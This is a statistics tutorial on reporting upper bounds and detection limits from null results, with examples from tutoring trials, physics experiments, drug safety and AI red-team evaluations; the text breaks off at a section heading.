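# Reporting bounds from null results when the effect size is unknown

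## Why a null result gives only an upper bound when the effect size is unknown

A null result is an experimental result statistically compatible with no effect. A drug trial produces one when treated patients do about as well as untreated ones. A physics experiment produces one when the instrument shows nothing beyond its ordinary noise. People use null results to reject theories that predicted an effect and to reassure others that an effect is absent.

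How useful a null result is depends on whether anyone said beforehand how large the effect should be. The effect size is how large an effect is on a stated scale, such as a difference in test scores or a ratio of death rates. If a theory predicts an effect of a definite size and a precise enough experiment doesn't find it, then the theory or some assumption behind the prediction is wrong. If the claim is only that some effect exists, no experiment of finite precision can refute it, because the effect may be too small to detect. The experiment then gives only an upper bound, which is the largest effect consistent with the data at a stated confidence level. The same problem arises in tests of AI models when a developer looks for a dangerous capability, doesn't find it, and has no agreed figure for how much of it would matter.

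### One trial at two levels of precision

Suppose a school system wants to know whether tutoring raises scores on a test marked out of 100. It tutors a randomly chosen group of pupils and compares their average score with that of the other pupils. The tutored pupils score 0.5 points higher on average, which is the trial's estimate of the effect.

Repeating the trial with new pupils would give a different estimate, because chance decides which pupils land in which group and which of them have a bad day. The standard error measures this scatter. In a reasonably large trial, about 68 repeats in 100 give an estimate within one standard error of the true effect, and about 95 in 100 give one within two. If the standard error here is 2 points, tutoring with no effect would produce a lead of 0.5 points or more about four times in ten, so a lead of 0.5 points is a null result.

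A confidence interval is a range calculated from the estimate and its standard error by a method that captures the true effect in a stated share of repeated studies. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. Here the estimate is 0.5 points and the standard error is 2, so the interval runs from −3.4 to 4.4 points. A reader who only wants to know how large the benefit could be can put all the permitted error on one side. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, which is 0.5 + 1.645 × 2, or about 3.8 points. If the true effect were larger than that, an estimate of 0.5 or lower would occur in fewer than 5 of every 100 repeats.

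If an advocate of tutoring promised 10 points, the trial refutes the promise. The estimate is 4.75 standard errors below 10, which would happen about once in a million trials if the promise were true. A promise of 1 point is consistent with the trial, since the estimate of 0.5 is only a quarter of a standard error below 1 and equally far from zero. If the advocate claimed only that tutoring does some good, the trial's upper bound can't refute the claim, because the effect could be positive but smaller than whatever bound the trial produces.

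The school system could pay for a larger trial. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of pupils, so a hundred times as many pupils would reduce it to 0.2. If the larger trial gives an estimate of 0.05, the upper bound is 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.2, or about 0.38. This rules out the promise of 1 point as firmly as the original trial ruled out the promise of 10. The promise of "some good" could still be true, because the gain could be 0.3 points or 0.1. Another hundredfold increase, to ten thousand times the original number of pupils, would lower the bound to a few hundredths of a point. Even an estimate of exactly zero leaves an upper bound of 1.645 standard errors. Harms and Lakens (2018), in *Making 'null effects' informative*, a guide to the statistics of null results, make an exception only for a researcher who measures the entire population and finds a difference of exactly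 zero.

A test's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Suppose we declare a benefit whenever the estimate exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. In the small trial, power is above 99.9% for an effect of 10 points and about 13% for an effect of 1 point. In the large trial, it is above 99.9% for 1 point and about 13% for 0.1 points. As the assumed effect shrinks towards zero, power falls towards the 5% false-alarm rate, so we are hardly more likely to declare a benefit when there is a tiny one than when there is none.

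### Why the data cannot separate a tiny effect from none

The underlying reason has to do with likelihood, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data that actually came in. Data favour one hypothesis over another to the extent that they were more probable under it, and the likelihood ratio expresses by how much. For an estimate x with standard error s and the usual bell-shaped scatter, the likelihood ratio of a supposed effect d against no effect is

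exp[ d(2x − d) / 2s² ]

When d is much larger than x, the expression in brackets is a large negative number and the ratio is close to zero, so the data count heavily against the supposed effect. As d shrinks towards zero, the expression also approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1, so the data become almost equally probable with or without the effect. This holds for every x and every s above zero. Better precision only changes how small d has to be for the ratio to be close to 1.

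| Supposed effect (points) | Likelihood ratio, small trial (estimate 0.5, standard error 2) | Likelihood ratio, large trial (estimate 0.05, standard error 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.000013 | effectively 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.000013 |
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.001 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 1.0001 | 1.001 |

The small trial's result is about 77,000 times more probable if tutoring does nothing than if it adds 10 points. The large trial gives about the same ratio for an effect of 1 point, but its result is almost as probable if tutoring adds 0.01 points as if it does nothing. In both columns, the ratio approaches 1 as the assumed effect shrinks toward zero.

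At the small trial's upper bound of 3.8 points, the formula gives a ratio of about 0.26, so the data are roughly four times as probable under no effect as under an effect of that size. This is moderate evidence against a 3.8-point effect. An effect slightly above the bound fits the data poorly but is still possible, and the evidence becomes overwhelming only for effects further above the bound.

"Tutoring has some effect" is a collection of hypotheses, one for each effect size, so it has no likelihood of its own. Sizes near zero fit the data as well as zero does, and the size equal to the estimate always fits slightly better, by a factor of 1.03 in both trials. Comparing the whole collection with zero, as a Bayes factor does, requires deciding how much weight to give each size, and the result depends partly on those weights. Harms and Lakens make the general point that researchers can evaluate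 a null hypothesis only against a specified alternative.

A null result cannot refute a theory that an effect exists unless the theory sets a minimum size for that effect. A theory that tutoring adds between 2 and 10 points leaves the exact size unknown, but the large trial still refutes it because the trial's upper bound of 0.38 points is below 2.

### Effects in either direction, and exact absence

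The argument needs two qualifications, the first of which is about direction. Tutoring might do harm, for instance by taking pupils out of lessons, and an upper bound on the benefit does not rule this out. If the small trial had given an estimate of −8, its upper bound would have been about −4.7, and reporting only that the benefit was below some figure would have hidden a substantial loss. When an effect can go either way, the bound has to apply to its magnitude. The small trial's 95% interval, from −3.4 to 4.4, supports the statement that the effect is no larger than 4.4 points in either direction.

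People sometimes know from theory that an effect is exactly zero. For example, tutoring in May cannot change a test score from April. But data alone cannot show that an effect is zero rather than just smaller than 0.38. Harms and Lakens add that an effect of exactly zero is often implausible, particularly in studies without random assignment, where one can argue that some small difference always exists.

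### A predicted size: the search for the ether

The most famous null result in physics refuted a theory, which was possible because the theory predicted the size of the effect. Nineteenth-century physicists thought light was a wave in a medium called the ether. In Augustin Fresnel's version, the Earth moves through an ether that stays at rest, except inside transparent bodies, which partially drag it along. Michelson and Morley (1887) tested the idea of an ether at rest in *On the Relative Motion of the Earth and the Luminiferous Ether*. Their instrument split a beam of light, sent the halves along two perpendicular arms, and recombined them to produce a pattern of light and dark fringes. If the Earth moves through the ether, light takes slightly longer to make the round trip along the direction of motion than across it. Rotating the instrument by 90 degrees swaps the arms' directions, so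 the fringes should shift.

Michelson and Morley could calculate the expected shift from quantities they already had. In fringe widths, it is 2D(v/V)², where D is the length of the light's path in wavelengths, v is the Earth's orbital speed and V is the speed of light. The squared ratio of the speeds is about one in a hundred million, and repeated reflection between mirrors had lengthened D to about eleven metres, or 20 million wavelengths of yellow light, so the expected shift was 0.4 of a fringe. They mounted the apparatus on a block of stone floating in mercury, rotated it slowly, and took readings at sixteen positions around noon and again in the early evening. The shift they found was certainly less than a twentieth of the prediction and probably less than a fortieth.

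Michelson and Morley's data gave an upper bound on the Earth's speed relative to the ether. Because the fringe shift is proportional to the square of that speed, they concluded that it was certainly less than a quarter of the Earth's orbital speed and probably less than a sixth. They wrote that any relative motion must be small, "quite small enough entirely to refute Fresnel's explanation of aberration". Fresnel's theory required the full orbital speed, so the bound could refute it without being close to zero.

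Michelson had tried the same thing in 1881, with a path only a tenth as long, and had also found nothing. That null result settled very little, because experimental error could have masked the predicted shift. He had overlooked the effect of the Earth's motion on the ray travelling perpendicular to it, and correcting for this halved the prediction to 0.04 of a fringe. The theory and the observed absence of a shift were the same in both years, but the predicted effect was larger relative to the error in the later experiment.

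The whole solar system moves through space at a speed that was poorly known in 1887. In their paper that year, Michelson and Morley conceded that this motion might by chance have cancelled the Earth's orbital motion during their July observations. They planned to repeat the measurement every three months to rule this out. No null result could count against George Stokes's rival theory, in which the ether at the Earth's surface is at rest relative to the Earth, because that theory predicts no shift. Michelson and Morley instead objected to it on mathematical grounds, because Hendrik Lorentz had shown that two of its assumptions were incompatible.

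### Many permitted sizes: the electron's electric dipole moment

Decades of searches for the electron's electric dipole moment have produced null results without ruling out that the moment exists. The moment measures how far the electron's charge is offset along its spin axis, in units of the electron's charge times a centimetre (e cm). A nonzero value violates a symmetry between matter and antimatter, and physicists look for it because the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, cannot explain why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Many proposed extensions of the Standard Model add heavy new particles that would give the electron a larger dipole moment than the Standard Model predicts.

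None of this fixes the size of the electron's electric dipole moment. *A new bound on the electron's electric dipole moment* (Roussy, Caldwell and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula that many of these extensions share. The moment grows with the square of the new particles' coupling to the electron and with the sine of an angle that describes how strongly the interaction breaks the symmetry, and it falls with the square of the particles' mass. A physicist can therefore keep such a theory after a null result by supposing a heavier particle or a smaller angle. *A precision measurement of the electron's electric dipole moment* (Cairncross, Roussy and colleagues, 2017) puts the natural scale in many extensions at 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻³⁰ e cm and the Standard Model's own prediction at or below about 10⁻³⁸. *ACME III*, an abstract for a 2026 conference poster on the ACME experiment, gives the Standard Model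 figure as 10⁻³⁵, so the sources differ by a factor of about a thousand or more even on that prediction.

Roussy and colleagues at JILA trapped hafnium fluoride ions, inside which an electron is exposed to a far stronger electric field than any laboratory can apply directly. They compared the energy of electrons whose spin pointed along the field with that of electrons whose spin pointed against it. To avoid steering the analysis towards an expected answer, they added an unknown offset to the data and removed it only after they had finished. About 620 hours of data gave an electric dipole moment for the electron of −1.3 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.0 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm and a systematic uncertainty of 0.6 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm, which is within one standard error of zero. Since the moment could have either sign, they bounded its magnitude at 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰ e cm with 90% confidence.

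This bound is about 2.4 times lower than the previous best. According to the formula, with coupling and angle held fixed, it extends the search to particles about 1.5 times heavier (the square root of 2.4). It also makes many theories harder to defend, because it lies near the bottom of the range that Cairncross and colleagues called natural. But it is still at least five orders of magnitude above the Standard Model's prediction. It would be odd to conclude from this bound that the electron has no dipole moment, since the Standard Model itself predicts a nonzero one. Only an exact symmetry could force the value to zero, and physicists already know that the relevant symmetry fails for quarks.

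As in 1887, the bound depends on nothing else cancelling the effect. A separate interaction between the electron and the atomic nuclei could shift the same energy levels, and Roussy and colleagues assumed it was absent when they calculated the bound of 4.1 × 10⁻³⁰. When they dropped that assumption and combined their data with ACME's earlier measurement on a different molecule, the bound weakened about fivefold, to 2.1 × 10⁻²⁹.

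*Electric Dipole Moments as Precision Probes of CP-Violating Top-Quark Interactions in SMEFT* (2026), a theoretical paper from September, still lists the JILA figure as the world-leading limit. The ACME collaboration is in the final stages of an experiment meant to reach the 10⁻³¹ level, according to a 2026 talk abstract also titled *ACME III*. Another null result there would lower the bound by roughly another factor of ten but leave the question open in the same way.

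In 2026 Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Muon g-2 Experiment Places New Constraints on a Forbidden Property of Muons* reported a dipole moment of (−0.35 ± 0.39) × 10⁻¹⁹ e cm for the muon, a heavier relative of the electron. The upper bound was 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁹ e cm at 95% confidence, about 1.5 times tighter than the previous direct bound. Physicists can also calculate a bound for the muon by scaling up the electron's, but only if new physics affects the two particles alike. The direct measurement is useful because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

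### Why "no significant effect" does not mean "no effect"

Outside physics, researchers often report a null result as "no significant effect", which readers often misread as evidence that there is no effect. A researcher computes the p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if there were no effect, and calls the result significant if the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, commonly 0.05. A p-value above that level means that the data would not be surprising if there were no effect. Finding out whether they would be surprising if there were an effect requires a separate calculation.

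Harms and Lakens illustrate this with an invented trial of meditation for back pain, with 332 patients in each group and a significance level of 0.01. Pain falls by 2.30 millimetres on a 100-millimetre scale in the meditation group and by 0.39 in the control group. The p-value is 0.101, so the difference is not significant. But the best estimate is a benefit of 1.9 millimetres, and a 99% interval calculated from the published spread of the scores runs from about 4.9 millimetres less pain to 1.1 millimetres more. By the likelihood formula, these data are almost four times as probable if the true benefit is 1.9 millimetres as if it is zero, so a reader who took "not significant" to mean "no effect" would have picked the hypothesis that fits the data worse.

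The tutoring trials show that a non-significant result can depend heavily on the size of the study. If the true effect is 1 point, the small trial misses it 87 times in 100, while the large trial almost never does. Two researchers could therefore report "no significant effect" and "a highly significant effect" of the same tutoring programme even though their data agree. The reverse mistake is also possible because, as Harms and Lakens point out, a large enough sample makes a difference significant even when it is too small to matter in practice. An equivalence test addresses whether an effect is too small to matter by fixing the threshold, called a margin, in advance.

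A null result can be misleading for reasons other than low power. EGAP's *10 Things Your Null Result Might Mean*, a guide from a network of researchers who run field experiments on governance, describes a hypothetical education department that offers counselling by text message to raise school attendance and finds no effect. The pupils who most needed help may have distrusted the adults at school and never met a counsellor. Pupils may already have had some counselling, so the trial tested only a slight addition. Or the schools may have defined "on time" so loosely that almost every pupil counted as punctual and the records could not show an improvement.

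A larger sample would tighten the bound but fix none of these faults. The bound would still apply only to this version of counselling, added to what the schools already provided and measured with this record. The department would still have learned little about how well a stronger programme would work or what effect a better measure would detect.

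## Computing the upper bound

An upper bound applies to one quantity, measured in one way. Before calculating it, and preferably before collecting data, a researcher has to decide what the quantity is, what counts as one trial, and what confidence level to use.

### Quantity, trial and confidence level

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give patients to make a scan easier to read. Doctors have used it on 167 patients, and none has had a serious reaction. This is enough data to bound the probability of a serious reaction. To bound how much riskier the new agent is than the old one, the researcher needs data on both agents and must also choose whether to state the extra risk as a difference or a ratio.

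A trial is one opportunity for the event to occur, and the simplest formulas assume that trials are independent. If the 167 patients had received 400 doses between them, reporting 400 trials would be wrong, because someone who tolerates the first dose will probably tolerate the second.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example of why the choice of unit matters. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, sampled five responses to each, and reported that four prompts had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. Four of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. Users receive individual responses, but nobody outside the company can calculate the rate among the 1,640 responses because Anthropic didn't publish how many were harmful. Kaur points out that an expert who sends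 a model a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has run one trial. Even with the right unit, a bound on a model's success rate applies only to the conditions tested.

The usual confidence level is 95%, but readers also need to know whether the bound is one-sided. The upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is higher than a one-sided 95% bound because it has a 2.5% risk of being too low, rather than 5%.

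### No events

Let p be the probability of the event in one trial. A trial passes without the event with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the more surprising a clean run becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which the probability of a clean run has fallen to α, the risk of error we accept:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

For a one-sided 95% bound, α is 0.05. With no events in 20 trials, 0.05^(1/20) is 0.861, so the bound is 13.9%. With none in 100, 0.05^(1/100) is 0.9705, so the bound is 2.95%. With none in 520, the size of one widely used set of harmful prompts, the bound is 0.57%.

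When n is large, the upper bound for α = 0.05 is approximately 3/n. We can write α^(1/n) as exp(ln α / n), and ln 0.05 is −2.996. Since exp(−x) is close to 1 − x when x is small, the bound 1 − α^(1/n) is close to 2.996/n, or about 3/n. *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) made this "rule of three" known to doctors. The rule always gives a slightly higher figure than the exact formula, so it errs on the cautious side.

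| Result | Exact one-sided 95% bound | Rule of three | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 13.9% | 15.0% | 16.8% |
| 0 of 100 | 2.95% | 3.00% | 3.62% |
| 0 of 520 | 0.574% | 0.577% | 0.707% |

The last column uses α = 0.025 in the same formula, which makes the shortcut about 3.7/n. A clinical study, *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, mistakenly describes 3/n, the one-sided 95% bound, as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval. The numerator for a one-sided bound is about 2.3 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%.

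*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applies the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the series included a major blood-vessel injury leading to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds ranged from 0.4% to 12%. Surgeons would be unlikely to recommend a way of removing the appendix that might kill or maim 12% of patients. Eypasch and colleagues note that the smaller series had higher bounds because they included fewer patients, which doesn't mean that their surgeons were more dangerous.

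The formula can also be solved for the number of trials when planning a study. Showing that p is below some value ε takes at least ln α / ln(1 − ε) trials with no events. At 95% confidence, that is 299 trials for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the example of cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients at a certain dose. Suppose seven patients also receive a treatment that might protect hearing. If none of them loses hearing, the 90% upper bound is 28%, just below the historical rate. This result is enough to justify a larger trial but gives little evidence about whether the treatment is safe. The plan is also fragile, because a single case of hearing loss would raise the bound above the historical rate.

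As in the tutoring trials, more data lower the bound but never bring it to zero. Chang (2026) makes this point for yes/no data in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*.

### What the bound is not

A 95% bound isn't an estimate of p, and it doesn't mean that p has a 95% probability of lying below it. That probability requires a prior, a distribution describing how plausible each value of p was before the study. For 0 of 100, a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, gives a bound of 2.92%, almost the same as the exact formula.

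Winkler and colleagues object that a uniform prior is absurd for most rare events, since it implies an even chance that the new contrast agent harms more than half of patients. The old agent harmed 0.15% of patients. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, twelve times as high, although nothing suggests that the new agent is worse. They therefore try a prior centred on the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk is below 0.75%. Under this prior, after 167 patients without a reaction, there is a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.11%.

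That number is far more useful if the prior is right, but most of the reassurance comes from the prior. Winkler and colleagues show that even among priors meant to express ignorance, the choice of prior can put the 95% point anywhere from almost zero to 1.8%. This is a good reason to publish the raw count and the bound from the exact formula, and to report separately any result that uses a prior.

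They also warn about using the bound in another calculation. A screening programme had tested about 13,000 newborns for rare metabolic disorders without a positive result when the daughter of one of the authors tested positive. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gave her a probability of less than 2% of having the disorder. Using the observed rate of zero gave a probability of 100%. Using the average false-positive rate from a prior based on expert advice gave about 5%. Assuming a high false-positive rate is cautious when judging the test, but it can understate the child's risk of having the disorder.

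### A few events

When one or more events occur, the same reasoning applies with a longer sum. The bound is the value of p at which the probability of seeing X events or fewer has fallen to α:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α, summing over k from 0 to X

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials have the event. With no events, only (1 − p)ⁿ is left. The resulting bound is the one-sided Clopper-Pearson bound, introduced in 1934. It has no simple formula when X is above zero, but *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) shows that it is the point below which a share 1 − α of the Beta(X + 1, n − X) distribution lies, which any spreadsheet can calculate.

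For 1 event in 100 trials, the upper bound is the solution of (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ + 100p(1 − p)⁹⁹ = 0.05, which is about 4.7%. The bound is 6.2% for two events and 7.6% for three. With no events it is 2.95%, so a single event raises it by more than half, and excluding one awkward case as not really an instance of the event changes the result substantially. These calculations attribute every event to the cause under study. If some events would have occurred anyway, the analysis has to account for them.

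Adding 1.645 standard errors to the estimate, as in the tutoring trial, does not work here. The standard error of an observed proportion p̂ is the square root of p̂(1 − p̂)/n. With no events, both the standard error and the resulting bound are zero. With 1 event in 100, the method gives 2.6%, well below the exact bound of 4.7%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small tests of language models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Their code uses a standard Python routine for the Clopper-Pearson interval, which returns the two-sided interval by default, so its upper limit for 0 of 100 is 3.62%.

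Statisticians disagree about whether Clopper-Pearson is the best replacement. It guarantees at least the stated confidence for every value of p, which is why some regulators require it, but the interval is wider than necessary for most values. Thulin calculates that the two-sided interval is wider than its main competitors by about 1/n, or one percentage point with 100 trials. Bowyer and colleagues instead recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which uses the standard error implied by each candidate p. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) uses Clopper-Pearson because the approximate methods can fall short of the stated confidence when the count is near zero or near n.

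For bounds from null results, Clopper-Pearson seems the better choice. A one-sided 95% Wilson bound for 0 of 100 is 2.63%. If the true rate were just above that, a clean run would occur 6.9% of the time, so the bound would be too low more often than the 5% it allows. Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation draws success rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so it mostly measures performance at rates far from zero. Intervals whose error rate is right on average may suit someone estimating hundreds of ordinary test scores, but anyone who claims that a harm is rare has promised a maximum error rate and should use a method that guarantees it.

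### Two groups

Comparing a treated group with an untreated one requires a bound on a difference or a ratio. Suppose a events occur among n₁ treated people and b among n₂ untreated people, with observed rates p₁ and p₂. When both counts are reasonably large, the one-sided 95% bound on the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) + 1.645 × √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

For the ratio we work with logarithms, because a ratio can't fall below zero but has no upper limit. The bound is

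(p₁/p₂) × exp( 1.645 × √[ 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂ ] )

The table applies both to two invented drug trials, neither of which found a significant effect.

| | Trial A: rare reaction | Trial B: common complication |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 12 of 10,000 | 420 of 1,000 |
| Untreated | 8 of 10,000 | 400 of 1,000 |
| Estimated difference | 0.04 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Upper bound on the difference | 0.11 percentage points | 5.6 percentage points |
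| Estimated ratio | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Upper bound on the ratio | 3.2 | 1.15 |

The manufacturer of drug A could truthfully announce that its drug causes at most 11 extra reactions per 10,000 patients, while a critic could truthfully say that the trial hasn't ruled out a tripling of the risk. In trial B, the relative bound is the one that sounds mild. "At most a 15% increase in risk" allows up to 56 extra complications per 1,000 patients.

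Reporting the untreated group's rate with either bound lets readers convert that bound into the other, at least roughly. This matters when the results will be applied to people unlike those in the trial. Suppose drug A is given to frail patients whose ordinary risk of the reaction is 80 in 10,000 instead of 8. If the drug adds a fixed amount of risk, the limit is still 11 extra reactions per 10,000. If it multiplies the risk, the limit of 3.2 on the ratio would allow about 175 extra. We can't tell from the trial which is right, and the choice of scale can hide the assumption.

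When one group has no events, the formula for the ratio involves dividing by zero. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* compares methods that avoid this and finds that the non-Bayesian ones mostly agree if the groups are of moderate size or larger. It advises caution with one Bayesian method, a regression on the logarithm of risk, because a ratio of zero corresponds to minus infinity on that scale, which pulls the whole interval towards zero.

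When neither group has any events, the risk ratio has no upper bound because the untreated risk could be arbitrarily close to zero. The risk difference can still be bounded using the treated group. If none of 100 treated patients has a reaction, the upper bound on the treated risk is 2.95%, so the upper bound on the risk added by the treatment is 2.95 percentage points.

When no events occur, the separate bounds for each group differ only because the numbers of patients differ, so comparing them can't replace these calculations. For example, the upper bound is 2.95% for a drug with no reactions in 100 patients and 0.57% for one with none in 520. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several rule-of-three bounds compounds their conservatism, so the result is more conservative than a 95% bound.

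Sometimes the same people or test questions appear in both conditions, as when a researcher tests pupils before and after a course. The usual method is to calculate the change for each one and treat the changes as a single sample. If pupils who score well before the course also tend to score well after it, this method gives a tighter bound than treating the two sets of scores as unrelated. However, Bowyer and colleagues warn that the usual standard-error formula for the changes is unreliable when the sample is small.

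### Trials that resemble one another

Trials often come in clusters, such as patients treated by one surgeon or test questions written from one template. If the surgeon is good, all their patients are likely to do well, so the tenth success adds less information than the first.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials in the same cluster. The correlation is 0 when trials in the same cluster are no more alike than trials from different clusters, and 1 when they always have the same result. Dividing the total number of trials by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

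Suppose a researcher observes no events in 500 trials, made up of 20 clusters of 25, and the correlation within clusters is 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, and the effective sample size is 500/3.4, or about 147. The rule of three then gives a bound of 2% instead of the 0.6% it would give for 500 independent trials. If the correlation were 1, the researcher would effectively have only 20 trials, and the exact bound would be 13.9%.

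These losses can be large in practice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calculates standard errors for language models on two popular tests, and allowing for clustering makes some of these errors more than three times as large. Tripling a standard error is equivalent to throwing away eight-ninths of the data.

The 2% figure is only a rough guide, as Kaur explains, because the design effect describes how clustering changes the variance of an average. A zero-event bound depends instead on the probability that no cluster produces any event, which depends on how the risk varies between clusters. Clopper-Pearson also requires a count of actual trials, and an effective sample size is usually not a whole number.

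A beta-binomial model deals with the variation directly. It gives each cluster its own event rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters A and B. The average rate is p = A/(A + B), and the correlation is ρ = 1/(A + B + 1). The probability that a cluster of m trials has no events is

(B/(A + B)) × ((B + 1)/(A + B + 1)) × … × ((B + m − 1)/(A + B + m − 1))

Raising the probability that a single cluster is clean to the power of the number of clusters gives the probability of a clean run. The bound is the average rate p at which that probability is 5%. With a correlation of 0.1, A + B is 9, and the bound for 20 clusters of 25 is 1.2%. This is twice the figure for independent trials but well below the rough estimate of 2%.

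The beta distribution is an assumption too. If most clusters carry no risk and the rest share a single rate, the same correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of 1.7%, reached when about one cluster in seven has a rate of 11.5%. The researcher also cannot estimate the correlation from a clean run, because 500 identical results contain no variation to analyse. The researcher has to take it from earlier data or choose a deliberately high value and say so. For the same reason, the correction in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, which adjusts the ordinary standard error, gives zero when there are no events. Reporting the number of clusters and their size at least lets readers try other correlations.

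### Stopping when the data look good

The formulas so far assume that the researcher fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose instead that a researcher wants to claim a rate below 3%, checks the Clopper-Pearson bound after every trial, and stops as soon as it drops below 3%. The researcher stops after 99 trials if there have been no events, after 157 if there has been one, and after 208 if there have been two.

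Suppose the true rate is exactly 3%, so that the claim would be false. The probability of stopping at trial 99 is 4.9%, within the nominal 5%. The possibility of stopping at trial 157 adds 2.6 percentage points, and trial 208 adds another 1.8. By then the risk of a false claim is 9.3%, nearly double the nominal rate, and a researcher who continued indefinitely would be certain to make the false claim eventually.

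Chang defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one after each trial, that all simultaneously contain the true value with a stated probability. Because the guarantee covers the whole series, the researcher can stop at any point for any reason and the interval at that point is still valid.

To build a confidence sequence, the researcher can assign weights to the possible rates before the first trial. After each trial, the researcher takes the weighted average of the data's probability under those rates and, for each candidate rate, divides it by the data's probability under that candidate. If the candidate is the true rate, this ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, by Ville's inequality. The researcher therefore rules out every candidate whose ratio has reached 20.

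With equal weight on all rates from 0 to 100%, the average probability of seeing no events in n trials is 1/(n + 1), and the upper bound is 1 − (0.05/(n + 1))^(1/n). For 0 of 100 this is 7.3%, more than twice 2.95%. A researcher who expects no events can put half the weight on a rate of exactly zero and spread the other half evenly, which reduces the bound to 3.6%. The researcher must choose the weights before seeing the data, because choosing them afterwards would bring back the original problem.

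Confidence sequences also narrow more slowly than ordinary intervals. *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (Chang, 2026) gives the width of a common type as roughly proportional to √(log n / n), compared with 1/√n for an ordinary interval. Versions based on betting are narrower for yes/no outcomes. If a researcher can commit to a number of trials and stick to it, the ordinary bound is tighter.

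### Several outcomes

A trial that looks for twenty kinds of harm produces twenty bounds. Each has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so if the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 64%. Pocock (1987) warned that clinical trials, with their many measurements, subgroups and treatment comparisons, would inevitably report some false positives. The corresponding danger for a null result is a falsely reassuring bound. This danger is greatest when the researcher looks at all twenty bounds and chooses the lowest for the headline.

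Bonferroni's correction divides the permitted error by the number of outcomes. For twenty bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each uses α = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. For 0 of 100, the bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%. The correction works whether or not the outcomes are related. The bound rises slowly as outcomes are added, because the numerator of the shortcut grows only with the logarithm of their number. It is about 3 for one outcome, 4.6 for five and 6 for twenty.

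When none of the twenty harms has occurred, a better method is to treat "any of these twenty harms" as a single event, defined in advance and counted once per patient. No events in 100 patients gives an upper bound of 2.95% on the rate of the combined event. No single harm can be more common than the combined event, so the same bound applies to all twenty at once without any correction. The method loses its advantage if one of the harms turns out to be common, because its cases raise the bound on the other nineteen, so a harm likely to be common, such as headache, should not be combined with a rare one, such as stroke.

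## Reporting what the experiment could have detected

Two laboratories can run the same experiment and publish different upper bounds because one of them happened to record fewer events. A reader who sees only the bound can't tell whether it is low because the experiment was sensitive or because of luck, so the report also needs to include the smallest effect the procedure could detect.

### The detection limit

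The detection limit is the smallest effect that the procedure would have detected with a stated probability. To calculate it, the researcher first sets the threshold at which a result counts as a detection, high enough to make false alarms rare when there is no effect. The researcher then chooses the power and finds the smallest effect that would cross the threshold that often. For bell-shaped scatter with standard error s, this is

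detection limit = (z₁ + z₂) × s

where z₁ is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and z₂ is 0 for 50% power, 0.84 for 80% and 1.645 for 95%.

In the small tutoring trial, with a standard error of 2 points, an estimate above 3.3 points counts as a detection. The detection limit is 3.3 points at 50% power, 5.0 at 80% and 6.6 at 95%. These limits don't depend on the trial's estimate of 0.5 points, so the school system could have calculated them before testing any pupils, given a reasonable guess at how much scores vary. The upper bound of 3.8 points could be calculated only after the trial, because it depends on the estimate.

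At 95% power, the detection limit is also the highest 95% upper bound that a null result could have produced. The largest estimate that would not count as a detection is 3.3 points, and adding 1.645 standard errors to it gives 6.6. At lower power, the detection limit can be above or below the upper bound from a particular null result.

The detection limit and the upper bound are equal in the simplest cases of the previous section. If a single event in 100 trials would have counted as a detection, the detection limit at 95% power is the rate at which 95% of runs contain at least one event. That rate is 2.95%, the same as the upper bound for 0 events in 100 trials. The two differ when some events occur even without an effect, as happens in most real experiments.

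### Three counts over a background of two

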